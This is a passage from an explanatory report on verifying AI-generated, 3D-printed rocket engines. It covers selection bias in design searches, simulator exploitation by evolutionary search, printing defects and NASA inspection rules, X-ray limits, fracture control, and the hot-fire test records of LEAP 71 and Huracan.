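Assume the errors eᵢ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ = 20 K. They vary because the simulation models some shapes more accurately than others. Running it again on the same shape would repeat the error.

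The software picks the lowest score, which belongs to the layout with the most negative error. The chance that one error is no worse than −x is Φ(x/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance that this holds for all 100 is

Φ(x/σ)¹⁰⁰

This reaches one half at x = 2.46σ, or 49 K. The mean is 2.51σ, or about 50 K. The winning layout therefore looks about 50 K cooler than it is, even though the simulation has no bias on a typical layout.

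If every layout really reaches 880 K and the limit is 850 K, a single layout has a 7% chance of passing by mistake. With 100 layouts, the chance that at least one passes is 99.9%, and the software reports that one. The bias grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 31 K for 10 to 65 K for 1,000.

An error that all the layouts share doesn't affect which one scores best. If three-quarters of the error variance is shared, the independent part has a standard deviation of 10 K, and the selection bias falls to 25 K. The shared part, typically about 17 K in either direction, is still in every score, and comparing the layouts can't reveal it.

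Real differences between the layouts also reduce the bias. If their true temperatures are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the winner's expected error is

2.51σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

When τ is 20 K, the winner looks 71 K cooler than the average layout, but only half of that gain is real. When τ is 60 K, the real gain is 143 K and the simulation overstates it by 16 K. A search is therefore well worth running while the designs differ by much more than the simulation's errors. Late in a search, the remaining candidates are often all good and similar to each other, so the errors matter more.

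The worst case for generated designs is when the simulation is less accurate for some shapes than for others. Suppose a search compares 100 equally good layouts, and the simulation's temperature errors have a standard deviation of 10 K for the 90 conventional ones and 40 K for the 10 unusual ones. An unusual layout will then have the lowest simulated temperature about 19 times out of 20, and will appear about 60 K cooler than it is. The search may therefore favour unusual shapes only because the simulation is less accurate for them.

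### Searches that exploit the simulator

A random batch of candidates may hit on large simulation errors by luck, but an evolutionary search can move towards them over many generations. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' accounts of this in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). In one, Robert Feldt was evolving control software for the cable brake that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. Solutions that seemed nearly perfect appeared almost at once. They produced a force so large that its value overflowed to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle stop. In a real landing, that force would have destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

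In another case, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and a program used it in a search for low-energy arrangements. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The model may have been accurate at realistic distances, but nobody had ruled out a distance of zero.

People noticed both failures because the results were absurd, but a simulation error that made a cooling layout look 50 K cooler than it is would not stand out.

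In engine design, surrogate models are a more likely source of trouble, because a search can call them many thousands of times. NASA's handbook notes that a surrogate has all the limitations of the simulation it is based on, plus its own. A learned surrogate may also overfit, matching its training data well but predicting badly elsewhere. Engineers can test for this by holding back part of the data, but the held-back designs usually resemble those in the training set, and a search may end at a design that doesn't. The handbook also recommends training data that cover abnormal conditions, and warns that engineers may be unable to evaluate a model whose maker keeps the training data private.

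The injector surrogate in *RocketAgent* was less accurate on designs found by searching with it than on held-back designs. On 118 held-back injectors, its predicted spray angle was off by an average of 3.7°. The researchers then ran seven searches, each with 16,160 calls to the surrogate, and simulated 140 of the resulting injectors in detail. The average error on these was 5.9°. The surrogate also estimated its own uncertainty, and about 95% of the simulated angles should have fallen within two standard deviations of the prediction, but only 81% did.

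The average error in predicted pressure, however, fell from 42 to 18 kPa on the fuel side and from 10.1 to 8.5 kPa on the oxygen side. The likely reason is that the fuel-side training data spanned roughly 2,700 kPa, while the searches probably aimed for more ordinary values that the surrogate predicts well. The searches also tried to match targets, whereas a search for the lowest possible value would have led more directly to extreme errors. So a search doesn't always make a surrogate less accurate, and good results on held-back data don't show whether it will. All of these errors were measured against a more detailed simulation of water flow, so they leave out any error that the simulation and the surrogate share.

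### Checking the winning design

An engineer can simulate the winner again with a second program that played no part in the search. If the second program's errors are independent of the first's, its estimate for the winner is right on average and the 50 K bias disappears. If the errors are equally large but have a correlation of 0.5, half the bias remains. Some correlation is likely, because different programs often use the same textbook formulas, and engineers tend to give both the same geometry and inputs. RocketAgent's sequence of checks used several programs, but they mostly calculated different quantities, so they did not check each other's estimates. A second program also becomes less useful if engineers keep searching until a design passes both, because it is then part of the search.

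During the search, the software penalizes uncertainty by adding a multiple of the estimated error to each predicted temperature, so an unusual layout needs a much lower predicted temperature than a conventional one to be chosen. *RocketAgent* applied a similar rule to its injectors, whose predicted pressure drop had to stay above 200 kPa after subtracting two standard deviations. For the fuel side of the chosen design, the prediction was 311 kPa with a standard deviation of 45 kPa, which leaves 221 kPa. Such a rule depends on an accurate uncertainty estimate, and the surrogate's estimate for the spray angle was too small. A heavy penalty also pushes the search back towards familiar shapes, which removes much of the reason for running the search.

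Margin is cruder, but it works without an error estimate for each design. With σ at 20 K as before, a layout that is actually just over the limit has a 2.3% chance of passing by mistake if the rules require a score at least 40 K below the limit. Keeping that chance at 2.3% for the best of 100 such layouts requires a margin of 70 K. Reviewers can set a suitable margin only if they know how many candidates the software tried, so the design record should include that number. The extra margin usually requires more pumping power or reduces efficiency, and it doesn't protect against anything the simulation leaves out, such as a missing load case or an instability.

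The strongest remedy is to physically test whatever made the design win. If a layout won because of an unusual junction between channels, engineers can print that section, pump water through it, and compare the pressure loss and the flow in each branch with the prediction, all before firing an engine. Water at room temperature doesn't absorb heat the same way as methane in a hot engine, so a good match would validate the predicted flow but not the predicted wall temperature.

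## Checking that the printed part matches the design

Even a well-validated simulation describes only the designed shape. The printed part always differs slightly from that shape, and in a cooled engine wall a tenth of a millimetre can matter. Inspectors have to find these differences, often in places they can't see or reach.

### How printed metal goes wrong

Pores are small, roughly round holes that form when the melted metal traps gas or when the laser drills too deeply into it. A few scattered pores hardly affect heat flow. But a pore 0.1 mm across spans a tenth of the thickness of a 1 mm wall, and a crack can start from it as the wall heats and cools.

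Lack-of-fusion flaws are usually worse. They are flat gaps that form where the laser fails to melt the powder fully or join it to the layer below, and they may still contain loose powder. In a chamber printed upright, such a gap runs horizontally through the wall, so it can let fuel leak from a cooling channel into the chamber.

Each new layer shrinks as it cools, but the solid metal underneath holds it back, which leaves stress in the part. This residual stress can warp the part when someone cuts it off the printer's base plate, or even crack it. *Agency Additive Manufacturing (AM) Certification Support Team (AACT) Risk Reduction* (Park, Tilson and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on critical parts that inspectors can't fully check, shows one such crack in a nickel-alloy component.

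Small errors in shape also affect the cooling. If the metal on every side of a channel designed to be 1 mm wide and 3 mm deep comes out 0.05 mm too thick, the channel shrinks to 0.9 mm by 2.9 mm. By the usual pipe-flow formulas, it then carries about 17% less coolant at the same pressure.

Printed metal is often weaker when a load pulls its layers apart than when the load runs along them. In a chamber printed upright, gas pressure stretches the wall mostly around its circumference, along the layers, and pulls less strongly across them. In one printed on its side, the greatest stress pulls across the layers in some places.

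Rough channel walls, which can triple the pressure loss, also give cracks more places to start. Powder left inside can block a channel.

### Controls before and during printing

NASA's *Additive Manufacturing Requirements for Spaceflight Systems* (NASA-STD-6030, 2021) sets out the rules for printed parts on crewed spacecraft. Because inspectors can't examine every cubic millimetre of a finished part, the rules begin with the process that makes the metal. If the same powder, machine, settings and heat treatment have produced sound metal many times, they will probably do so again.

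Manufacturers buy powder to a specification that covers its chemistry, particle size and cleanliness. They can reuse powder left over after a print, but it changes with use, so they have to sieve it, blend it with new powder and stop reusing it at a limit supported by tests. If powder no longer meets the specification, they can't make it usable again by adding new powder.

Engineers also qualify each printer. They print samples, cut through them and examine at least 6 square centimetres of metal at 50 times magnification. Cracks, unmelted powder, a single pore larger than 0.1 mm or total porosity above 0.25% can count against the printer. Engineers must qualify each laser separately, since one can malfunction while the others work well, and the samples must include zones where two lasers overlap. A companion standard, which NASA (2026) revalidated in January, covers the equipment and the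 facility.

The settings then stay fixed. NASA's rules exclude printers that adjust the laser during a print in response to sensor readings, because someone would also have to qualify the software that makes the adjustments.

During each production print, the machine makes test pieces beside the part. They usually stand upright, because a bad print first loses strength across its layers. A laboratory pulls them apart and compares the results with earlier prints. This can reveal a bad batch of powder or a weak laser, but NASA warns that test pieces may miss a local or brief fault. Test pieces may also differ from a thin cooling wall printed in the same run. Park and colleagues found that the flaws in GRCop-42, a copper alloy for combustion chambers, varied with sample thickness.

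Cameras and other sensors can record every layer as it is printed. According to 3D Printing Industry, GKN Aerospace uses software in Sweden that collects live data from its printers and detects anomalies with trained models. But an anomaly in an image isn't always a flaw in the finished metal, because the laser may melt that spot again when it prints the next layer. NASA encourages using monitoring to decide where to inspect, but doesn't accept it as a full replacement for inspection.

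### Heat treatment, flow and pressure

The loose powder has to come out before heat treatment, because the heat can fuse it to the channel walls. Fraunhofer ILT's *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine* reports that LEAP 71's smaller copper aerospike, with 5 kN of thrust, was cleared of powder first and then heat-treated.

Heat treatment relieves residual stress and makes the metal more uniform. For its higher-risk metal parts, NASA also requires hot isostatic pressing, in which hot gas at very high pressure squeezes the part until its internal pores close. Engineers can ask for an exception if the part is too big for the available equipment. The process can't close a crack that is open to the surface, because the gas gets inside it. Park and colleagues show a lack-of-fusion flaw in Inconel 718 that had collapsed under pressing. If the two faces of such a flaw don't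 bond, the flaw remains a weak point and is harder to see.

A flow test pushes liquid or gas through the channels. TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024) describes one from the day LEAP 71 first fired an engine. The 5 kN copper chamber had cooling channels as narrow as 0.8 mm, and nobody had scanned it since the powder was removed. The team put it in an ultrasonic bath of alcohol. The alcohol turned yellow, and specks of metal cuttings floated up. The team also blew compressed air through the channels.

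The team worried that particles could block a channel, or that the liquid oxygen could carry a loose chip of copper into a wall and make a spark. The head of the test site suspected the yellow colour came from cutting fluid, which could ignite inside the injector if it met oxygen. The part also didn't fully match the design, because the machinists had run out of time to take 2.3 mm off some inner bores.

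The team then blew nitrogen through the engine, aiming for 0.67 kg/s. They got 0.583 kg/s at 24 bar, and minutes later 0.654 kg/s at only 15 bar. If the two pressures are comparable, the engine's resistance to flow had fallen by roughly half. Debris probably caused some of the resistance in the first test, as people at the stand also suspected, because the roughness of the channels doesn't change in a few minutes. The engineers mostly blamed that roughness for the unexpected pressure loss. LEAP 71 later changed the channel shapes that Noyron produces.

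Measuring the total flow can miss a single blocked channel. The 20 kN engine sized earlier had about 90 channels around its throat, so one blockage would reduce the flow by about 1%. That is too little to notice when nobody knows exactly how rough the channels are, but the wall beside the blocked channel could still burn through.

In a proof test, engineers load the part beyond its expected maximum load to show that it holds. NASA asks for this on nearly every part whose failure would matter, and suggests 1.2 times the maximum load where no other rule applies. A chamber with a maximum pressure of 50 bar would have to hold 60 bar, or more if the test is cold, because the metal is weaker when hot. A cold test also leaves out the stress caused by one face of the wall being hundreds of degrees hotter than the other. It is good for finding leaks and badly weakened areas, but can't show that the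 inner wall will survive a firing.

### What X-rays can and can't see

X-ray tomography is the main way to look inside a finished part. A machine takes hundreds or thousands of X-ray images as the part turns, and software combines them into a three-dimensional map. Inspectors can then compare each channel with the design file and look for pores and trapped powder.

The map shows less detail for wider parts. Quality Magazine says a detector 2,000 pixels wide can resolve details of 0.05 mm in a part 100 mm across, and recommends the method for parts up to 300 mm across. The same detector would map an engine 500 mm across at 0.25 mm per pixel. A flaw usually has to cover two or three pixels to stand out, so inspectors would struggle to find anything smaller than about 0.5 mm.

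Thick metal also blocks the X-rays. The share that gets through a thickness t is

I / I₀ = e^(−μt)

where μ depends on the metal and on the energy of the X-rays. For Inconel 718 and X-rays of 400 kiloelectronvolts (keV), μ is about 0.78 per centimetre, so 1 cm of metal lets through 46% and 5 cm only 2%.

A thin-walled chamber can still put a lot of metal in the way. A ray that grazes the inside of a round wall, with outer radius R and thickness t, passes through a length of

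2√(2Rt − t²)

In a chamber 500 mm across with a wall 10 mm thick, the longest straight path through the metal is 140 mm. At 400 keV, about one X-ray in 55,000 gets through that much metal. At 1,000 keV, about one in 1,100 does, so laboratories use particle accelerators as X-ray sources for large parts. Beshears's *Computed Tomography Inspection and Analysis for Additive Manufacturing Components* describes scans at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center with a 2,000 keV accelerator. But higher energies reduce contrast. A pore 0.1 mm across changes the brightness behind it by about 0.8% at 400 keV and 0.5% at 1,000 keV. Quality Magazine describes imaging with neutrons, which can reveal flaws in dense metal that X-rays miss, although few factories have a neutron source.

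Long, curved channels are harder to inspect. An inspector can look along a straight hole with a small camera or choose one good angle for an ordinary X-ray. A channel that winds around the throat has no single good angle, and from any direction part of it lies behind a lot of metal. Scattered X-rays also add streaks to the map, which can hide a thin layer of powder or look like one.

Tight cracks are the most dangerous defects that a scan can miss. A crack 5 mm long but only 0.01 mm wide can be invisible in a scan that clearly shows harmless round pores.

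Kim, Pintar and colleagues found in *The Influence of X-Ray Computed Tomography Acquisition Parameters on Image Quality* that the scanner's settings also affect the chance of detecting printing defects. Inspectors therefore have to prove what they can find. A common target is a 90% chance of detection, shown with 95% confidence. Finding 29 flaws out of 29 is enough, because an inspector with only a 90% chance of finding each flaw would find all 29 less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). For this test, a manufacturer can print a copy of the part with deliberate flaws inside.

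### Flaws too small to find

Fracture control is the set of rules that engineers use to keep cracks from causing a disaster. Under NASA's rules, engineers assume that a part contains flaws just too small for inspectors to detect and show that it will survive anyway, as ASNT's *NASA Explores Data-Driven Approach to Risk-Informed NDE for Spaceflight Hardware* explains. (ASNT is the American Society for Nondestructive Testing.)

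The basic formula is

K = Yσ√(πa)

K, the stress intensity, measures how severely a crack loads the metal at its tip. The stress in the part is σ, the depth of the crack is a, and Y depends on the shapes of the crack and the part. The part breaks when K reaches the metal's fracture toughness, K_c.

Consider a thick section of an engine that helps to carry the thrust. The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real engine. With a toughness of 70 MPa√m, a stress of 600 MPa and Y = 1.12, the critical crack depth is

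a = (1/π) × (K_c / Yσ)² = (1/π) × (70 / 672)² ≈ 0.0035 m

or 3.5 mm. In a cooling wall 1 mm thick, a crack would go right through and leak long before it reached that depth.

Inspectors need to find much smaller cracks, because vibration makes cracks grow. Suppose the section vibrates 500 times a second during a 500-second burn, or 250,000 cycles. Engineers often require a part to survive four times its planned life, which here is a million cycles. Suppose also that the stress varies by 100 MPa in each cycle, and that each cycle deepens the crack by 10⁻¹¹ × ΔK³ metres, where ΔK is the variation in K. A crack about 0.3 mm deep would then grow to 3.5 mm over the million cycles. A NASA handbook on printed spacecraft parts (2024) calls this starting depth the critical initial flaw size. It would be even smaller for a reusable engine.

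Park and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the 0.3 mm at which a flaw becomes dangerous with the smallest flaw inspectors can reliably find and the largest the process normally produces. If inspectors can reliably find flaws of 0.2 mm, they can reject any part with a dangerous one. If they can find only flaws of 0.5 mm or larger, but the process normally produces none larger than 0.1 mm, the part is safe provided nothing unusual happened during the print. If the process often produces flaws of 0.3 mm, some parts will contain dangerous ones, so engineers have to change the process or reduce the stress.

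A proof test at 1.2 times the stress doesn't help much in this example, because it would break the part only if a crack were already deeper than about 2.4 mm.

Engineers can sometimes skip most of this analysis for ordinary metal parts they class as low-risk, but not for printed parts. NASA (2024) added a reminder of this to its fracture control standard.

### One piece of Inconel

LEAP 71's metre-tall aerospike, the XRA-2E5, combines most of these difficulties. The Shanghai company HBD printed it in Inconel 718 as a single piece, in 289 continuous hours. According to Aspire Space, methane cools the outer chamber and liquid oxygen cools the central spike.

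An engine printed as a single piece has no joints to leak, which is particularly valuable when its two coolants would burn if they mixed. But technicians can't take it apart. They can remove the injector from a bolted engine to inspect it, test its flow and replace it. On a one-piece engine, they have to inspect the injector in place, and a serious flaw anywhere may mean scrapping an engine that took 12 days to print.

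NASA's rules are a useful measure of how hard such an engine is to verify, though they don't bind Aspire Space. NASA sorts printed parts by the consequence of failure. Failure of a Class A part could kill someone or end the mission. Failure of a Class C part would be only a minor inconvenience, and these parts need just two test pieces in each print and no internal inspection. Everything else is Class B. NASA subdivides Classes A and B by how heavily the part is loaded and by a printing risk score, where 5 or more points is high. A one-piece cooled engine would probably score as follows.

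| Question | Points for "no" | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors reliably check every surface and volume, or does a proof test load the part adequately? | 5 | No |
| Can someone remove the rough printed surface wherever fatigue matters? | 3 | No, because of the channels |
| Can someone reach and smooth every surface that touched a temporary support? | 3 | Yes, if the channels need no supports |
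| Are the walls at least eight melted tracks thick, or about 1 mm? | 2 | Borderline |
| Are the critical regions free of supports? | 2 | Yes, if well designed |

That gives at least 8 points. The load on the wall would also count as high, since the hot face of a cooled wall usually deforms slightly and permanently with each firing. On a crewed rocket, the engine would therefore belong in subclass A1, the most demanding.

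For such a part, NASA expects the manufacturer to print a complete trial copy and cut it up to examine the metal inside. It also expects inspection of the whole volume, and the production plan has to identify any region that inspectors can't check and that depends on process control alone. The trial copy for the XRA-2E5 would take another 289 hours to print.

Aspire Space reports that HBD printed the engine successfully on the first attempt. An uninterrupted print is a good sign, because a part cools and shrinks when printing stops, which can leave a weak layer. NASA treats every unplanned stop as a fault that must be recorded and assessed. But finishing a print doesn't show that the metal is sound. When the companies announced the engine in March 2026, it had not yet gone through its acceptance checks, and they gave no results from scans or test pieces.

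### What comes from printing and what from the generator

Most of these problems would affect any printed engine, whether a person or software designed it. For example, Fraunhofer's *ASPIRER* describes a cooled Inconel 718 aerospike that the German research organisation is developing with TU Dresden. The engine's builders also have to deal with pores, rough channels and trapped powder.

A printed part can fail even when no AI was involved in its design. In March 2025 a Cozy Mk IV, a small home-built aircraft, lost engine power on its final approach to Gloucestershire Airport and hit an antenna array. The aircraft was a total loss, and the pilot had minor injuries. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that a 3D-printed plastic elbow in the engine's air intake had softened in the heat and collapsed (AAIB, 2026).

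When investigators tested two samples from the elbow, the plastic softened at 52.8 °C and 54.0 °C. A previous owner had bought the elbow at an American air show and understood from the seller that it softened at 105 °C, which seemed safe because the epoxy in the aircraft's plans softened at 84 °C. The elbow also lacked the aluminium tube that stiffened the inlet in the plans. The Light Aircraft Association had approved the modified fuel system, but the owner had left the elbow off the parts list, so the association's engineers never assessed it.

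The elbow had lasted 37 flying hours, so a short trial would not have exposed the problem, but a simple laboratory test of the plastic would have. NASA bans plastic from Class A printed parts. For Class B parts, it requires that the plastic's softening temperature be measured and that the part not cross that temperature in service.

Generators make some of these problems worse. Channels that twist, split and narrow are harder to clear of powder and to scan. Drawing one takes a person a lot of work, which discourages it, but software can easily produce hundreds. One of the people at LEAP 71's first firing didn't trust channels narrower than about 1.5 mm, mainly because long ones are difficult to empty.

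Optimisation can also make small flaws more dangerous. The critical crack depth falls with the square of the stress, so a search that trims metal until the stress rises by 40% halves the crack depth that the part can tolerate. The design may still meet its strength requirement, but some dangerous flaws may now be too small for inspection to find.

Frequent redesign requires more trial copies as well as repeated qualification tests. A qualified combination of powder, machine and settings can be used for many designs, but NASA expects a new trial copy whenever the shape changes in a way that matters.

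Engineers can reduce these problems by making ease of inspection one of the generator's requirements. They could set a minimum channel width, require openings for removing powder and inserting a camera, and limit how much metal an X-ray has to cross. These requirements sacrifice some performance. If the channels in the 5 kN engine were 1.5 mm wide at their narrowest instead of 0.8 mm, with the same number, depth and flow, the coolant there would move about half as fast and remove heat over 40% less effectively. The designer would have to make up for the lost cooling another way.

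## What firing an engine proves, and the test record so far

Inspection can show that a printed engine closely matches its design, but the design may still be wrong. A hot-fire test exposes the engine to heat, pressure and vibration at once, a combination that no simulation or cold test fully reproduces. But a first firing usually lasts only seconds, while a flight engine may have to burn for several minutes and start more than once.

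### What engineers measure

Engineers bolt the engine to a stand and measure its thrust with a load cell, a type of force sensor. Flow meters record how much fuel and oxidiser the engine uses. Other sensors record pressures and temperatures in the pipes, the coolant and the engine wall.

Some of the most useful test results, such as combustion efficiency, come from combining measurements. In the 20 kN sizing example, chamber pressure times throat area, divided by mass flow, gave a speed. The propellants set an upper limit on that speed. After a firing, engineers calculate the speed from the measurements and divide it by the limit to get the combustion efficiency. If the pressure, area and flow are each uncertain by 1%, an efficiency of 93% is uncertain by about 1.6 percentage points.

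This figure is an average over the whole chamber. An engine can burn its propellants well overall and still have one badly aimed jet that overheats a strip of wall. The coolant's temperature rise has the same limitation, since it measures the heat absorbed by the whole wall and not the amount that arrived at the throat. Engineers therefore add local probes. A probe on the wall surface that touches the flame would disturb the gas or melt, so they usually calculate the wall's highest temperature from readings deeper in the metal.

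At LEAP 71's first firing, in June 2024, some sensors touched the copper wall and others reached into the coolant. TCT Magazine, which had a reporter at the site, says the team ran short of time and plugged half the sensor ports with blanks. The engine still ran, but nobody could check the predictions that the missing sensors would have tested.

### What a short burn can miss

A thin copper wall heats through in hundredths of a second, but the rest of an engine takes longer. LEAP 71 expected its first engine to settle after about five seconds, and TCT Magazine reported that it did reach a steady state. In a steady state the readings have stopped changing much, but slow damage can continue, so the magazine's conclusion that the engine "can be operated for as long as needed" is too strong.

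Hot kerosene leaves carbon on the walls of the cooling channels. With a heat flux of 10 megawatts per square metre and a carbon conductivity of 1 W/(m·K), a layer 0.01 mm thick would make the wall 100 °C hotter. If that layer built up steadily over 200 seconds, a 12-second burn would make the wall 6 °C hotter, which engineers could easily overlook. Long burns are the direct way to find problems that develop this slowly. Blue Origin's BE-3U, the upper-stage engine of the New Glenn rocket, ran for 1,004 seconds without stopping in a recent ground test (Lausson, 2026, *1 004 secondes de feu*).

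Starting and shutting down strain the wall, and even a very long burn includes only one of each. At each start, the cooler metal around the hot face limits its expansion and compresses it. At shutdown, the same metal stretches it again. If this would crack the wall after 100 cycles, two firings would use up 2% of its life, and an inspector would probably see nothing wrong. An engine that looks undamaged after two firings might last ten starts or a thousand.

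Starts also vary. The propellants may be warmer than last time, a valve may open a few hundredths of a second late, or the metal may still be hot from an earlier burn. The standard *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (2023) therefore calls for engineers to test starts at the extremes of all these conditions. Murphy, Thomas and colleagues wrote it at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US Space Force.

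Combustion instability may need a trigger that doesn't occur during a short test. Engineers can provide one with a bomb test, in which they set off a small explosive charge inside the running chamber and check that the pressure waves die away. They also need fast sensors. Measuring a wave that repeats 7,000 times a second requires well over 14,000 readings a second, and a slower instrument may show a steady pressure while the chamber is shaking badly. Murphy and colleagues add that gas in the propellant lines has caused trouble, particularly in engines that rely on tank pressure instead of pumps.

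An engine may work at its design point and fail at other operating points. Lissner told TCT Magazine that at low thrust, less coolant flows and the wall gets hotter, while at high thrust, the pressure rises and the chamber is more likely to burst.

Murphy and colleagues divide the operating range into bins, each covering no more than 5% of maximum power and 5% of the normal mixture ratio. An engine that throttles from 50% to 100%, with a mixture that can vary by 10% either way, has 10 × 4 = 40 bins. Qualification firings have to run the engine in each bin for at least as long as it will operate there during its life.

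### LEAP 71's engines

LEAP 71 has given details of only some of its firings. All the engines below burn their fuel with liquid oxygen.

| Engine | Date | Fuel | Burns | Outcome | Confirmation from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kN bell | 14 June 2024 | Kerosene | 3.5 s and 12 s | No damage found | Reporter, test site and university |
| 5 kN aerospike | 18 December 2024 | Kerosene | One, of uncertain length | Ran hotter than intended | Heat-treatment partner |
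| 20 kN bell | Around the end of 2025 | Methane | Length not given | Steady state, efficiency above 93% | None |
| 20 kN aerospike | Same campaign | Methane | One, length not given | Reached 50 bar, trouble at start-up | None |
| 200 kN aerospike (XRA-2E5) | No reported firing | Methane | – | – | – |

The evidence is strongest for the first engine. Its first burn lasted 3.5 seconds and used 1.8 parts of oxygen to one of kerosene, instead of the intended 2.3. The extra fuel made the gas several hundred degrees cooler, so the test was gentler on the engine. The second burn used the intended mixture. It started five minutes before a 6 pm noise curfew and used the remaining propellant, so the schedule and propellant supply limited it to 12 seconds, not the engine. Engineers later took the engine apart at Sheffield and found no damage, according to TCT Magazine.

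Airborne Engineering, which owns the test site, confirms the thrust in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024). It also describes the burn as "long duration", which is fair for a first firing but not for a flight engine. The University of Sheffield also confirms that the day of firing was successful. The detailed results come from LEAP 71, which says that the chamber stayed at around 140 °C and cooled better than expected. The surface in contact with the flame was probably hotter.

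The 5 kN aerospike followed six months later, in a campaign that fired four engines in four days. Liquid oxygen cooled its spike and kerosene cooled its outer wall. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine* reports that the engine fired on the first attempt but ran hotter than intended. LEAP 71 decided not to risk further runs and planned to cut the engine in half to inspect it. Fraunhofer ILT, which heat-treated the engine, also calls the firing successful. The blog wordlessTech gives a burn time of 11 seconds, but this is weak evidence.

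Surviving a first burn with a largely untested layout was an achievement, but it did not show that the engine's cooling was good enough for repeated use. Schwaar (2025), in *Aerospike alive!*, reports that the 5 kN aerospike later survived more firings. If LEAP 71 cut up the first engine as planned, the later firings must have used another copy, perhaps with a revised design.

A team at the German Aerospace Center had already fired a printed methane aerospike for the Spanish company Pangea Aerospace in November 2021, according to DLR (2021).

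The only available account of the two 20 kN engine tests is LEAP 71's own. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* and 3D Printing Industry both report it, but neither gives a test site or burn times. The approximate date in the table is based on the company's remark that it had been firing engines for 18 months.

The bell engine reached its intended pressure and thrust. LEAP 71 considers a combustion efficiency above 93% a strong result for a first firing, which seems reasonable, although engines in service often exceed 97%. With the same nozzle, 4% less efficiency means about 4% less thrust from each kilogram of propellant.

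The 20 kN aerospike's record is more mixed. It reached its full chamber pressure of 50 bar, so the injector passed roughly the right flow and the walls held for that burn. But LEAP 71 reports a steady state only for the bell engine. It hasn't published a burn time or wall temperatures for the aerospike, so there is no public evidence that the spike can be cooled for long at this size. The start-up problems then prevented a second burn. The company hasn't explained their cause, but it plans to add a new ignition system that it tested in the same week. An aerospike may be harder to light because the flame has to spread around a ring-shaped chamber before unburned propellant collects on the far side.

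The XRA-2E5, the one-piece engine from the previous section, is ten times as powerful. In March 2026 Aspire Space said a full firing campaign would follow later in the year, but there appears to be no public report of a firing as of early December. LEAP 71 had hoped to fire a 200 kN aerospike before 2027 and a 2,000 kN bell engine by 2029, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 commences two development tracks for 200kN aerospike & 2000kN bell-nozzle*. LEAP 71 needs a bigger test stand than the one it used in 2024, because Airborne Engineering (2026) offers tests only up to 40 kN.

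### Four engines and ten service lives

The Aerospace Corporation's standard, by Murphy and colleagues, doesn't bind LEAP 71, and programmes may adapt it, but it is still a good guide to what a cautious launch customer would want. For a typical engine with turbopumps, the standard calls for at least four engines equivalent to the flight design, at least two of them made with the same materials, tools and processes as the flight engines.

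One engine has to complete four service lives, in both running time and starts, and the other three have to complete two each. A service life includes ground tests as well as flight. For example, an engine that flies once for 400 seconds after two acceptance firings of 100 seconds each has a service life of 600 seconds and three starts. The four engines together would have to run for 6,000 seconds and start 30 times. One of them would also need a single burn of 440 seconds, 10% longer than the flight, and one would have to run 2% beyond the extremes of thrust and mixture ratio.

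By comparison, LEAP 71's first engine ran for 15.5 seconds and started twice. It was a research engine without pumps, so it is fairer to judge it against the standard's relaxed option for simple, pressure-fed engines, which might require only two engines, each tested for two service lives. In the example, that is still 2,400 seconds and 12 starts.

Murphy and colleagues expect early failures during development, so the aerospike's start-up trouble doesn't mean the design is hopeless. In the programmes for the Saturn V's F-1 and J-2 engines and the Space Shuttle's main engine, about 90% of the failures occurred in the first 80% of development tests. The rest occurred in the last 20%, which is a good reason to keep testing after a few clean runs.

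Under the standard, if a failure forces a change to the engine, the failed engine normally no longer counts towards the four. Engineers may qualify a part by similarity only if the changes are minor, the expected failure modes are the same and the safety margins are at least as large. A scaled-up engine may count as a new design for many purposes. This weakens Aspire Space's argument that firings at lower thrust validated the XRA-2E5's "core design approach". Those firings may have validated some of the cooling calculations, but a customer following the standard would still have to test the large engine almost from scratch.

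After the firings, engineers are supposed to take each qualification engine apart and inspect every piece. If the engine is a single piece, they have to cut it up, which makes it useless for further tests.

### Huracan's 26 firings

Huracan's development is more typical. It is a methane engine for lunar landers that produces 15 kN of thrust in a vacuum and uses electric motors to drive its pumps. Its maker, The Exploration Company, has licensed the rocket version of Noyron, but there is no public sign that Noyron designed this engine.

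In early 2026 the first development model completed 26 firings in a seven-week campaign, with a total burn time of 375 seconds, according to The Exploration Company (2026). The average burn was about 14 seconds, only slightly longer than LEAP 71's 12-second burn, but the campaign included more firings and a wider range of conditions. The team throttled the engine between 50% and 100%, restarted it, and compared two versions of the injector and chamber. The longest burn lasted 53 seconds, limited by the size of the propellant tanks.

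The oxygen pump reached its limit on the last day, after more than 100 tests and over 20 minutes of running in liquid nitrogen and oxygen across three campaigns. The company is still investigating the cause. A single successful firing could not have revealed this problem, which can only occur in an engine with a pump.

Huracan is still well short of qualification. The Exploration Company plans to test a more flight-like model in early 2027, so the 375 seconds of firing were on a design that will change.

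### Counting successes

Suppose an engine passes n independent tests without a failure, and its true chance of passing each one is R. The chance of this clean record is Rⁿ. To find a lower limit on R with 90% confidence, set the chance equal to 10%:

Rⁿ = 0.1, so R = 0.1^(1/n)

After one success, the limit is only 10%, because an engine that fails nine times in ten would still pass its first test one time in ten. The limit rises to 56% after four successes, 90% after 22, and 99% after 230.

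The formula applies only if every test uses the same design under conditions that represent actual use. Twenty-two 12-second burns are little evidence that an engine can burn for 400 seconds. Someone also has to define success before the tests, because the same result can pass one requirement and fail another. The 20 kN aerospike, for example, would pass if it was required to reach full pressure but fail if it was required to fire twice.

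The count must also include every failure. If all 26 Huracan firings had tested the same design and succeeded, the limit would be 92%, and with one failure it would be 86%. Neither figure is a sound estimate for Huracan, because the team changed the hardware and deliberately pushed some components past their design limits.

### What physical knowledge adds

Rocket makers rarely run 230 identical tests, yet they fly engines they expect to work more than 99% of the time. They can justify some of this confidence because the formula uses only whether an engine passed, not how close it came to failing.

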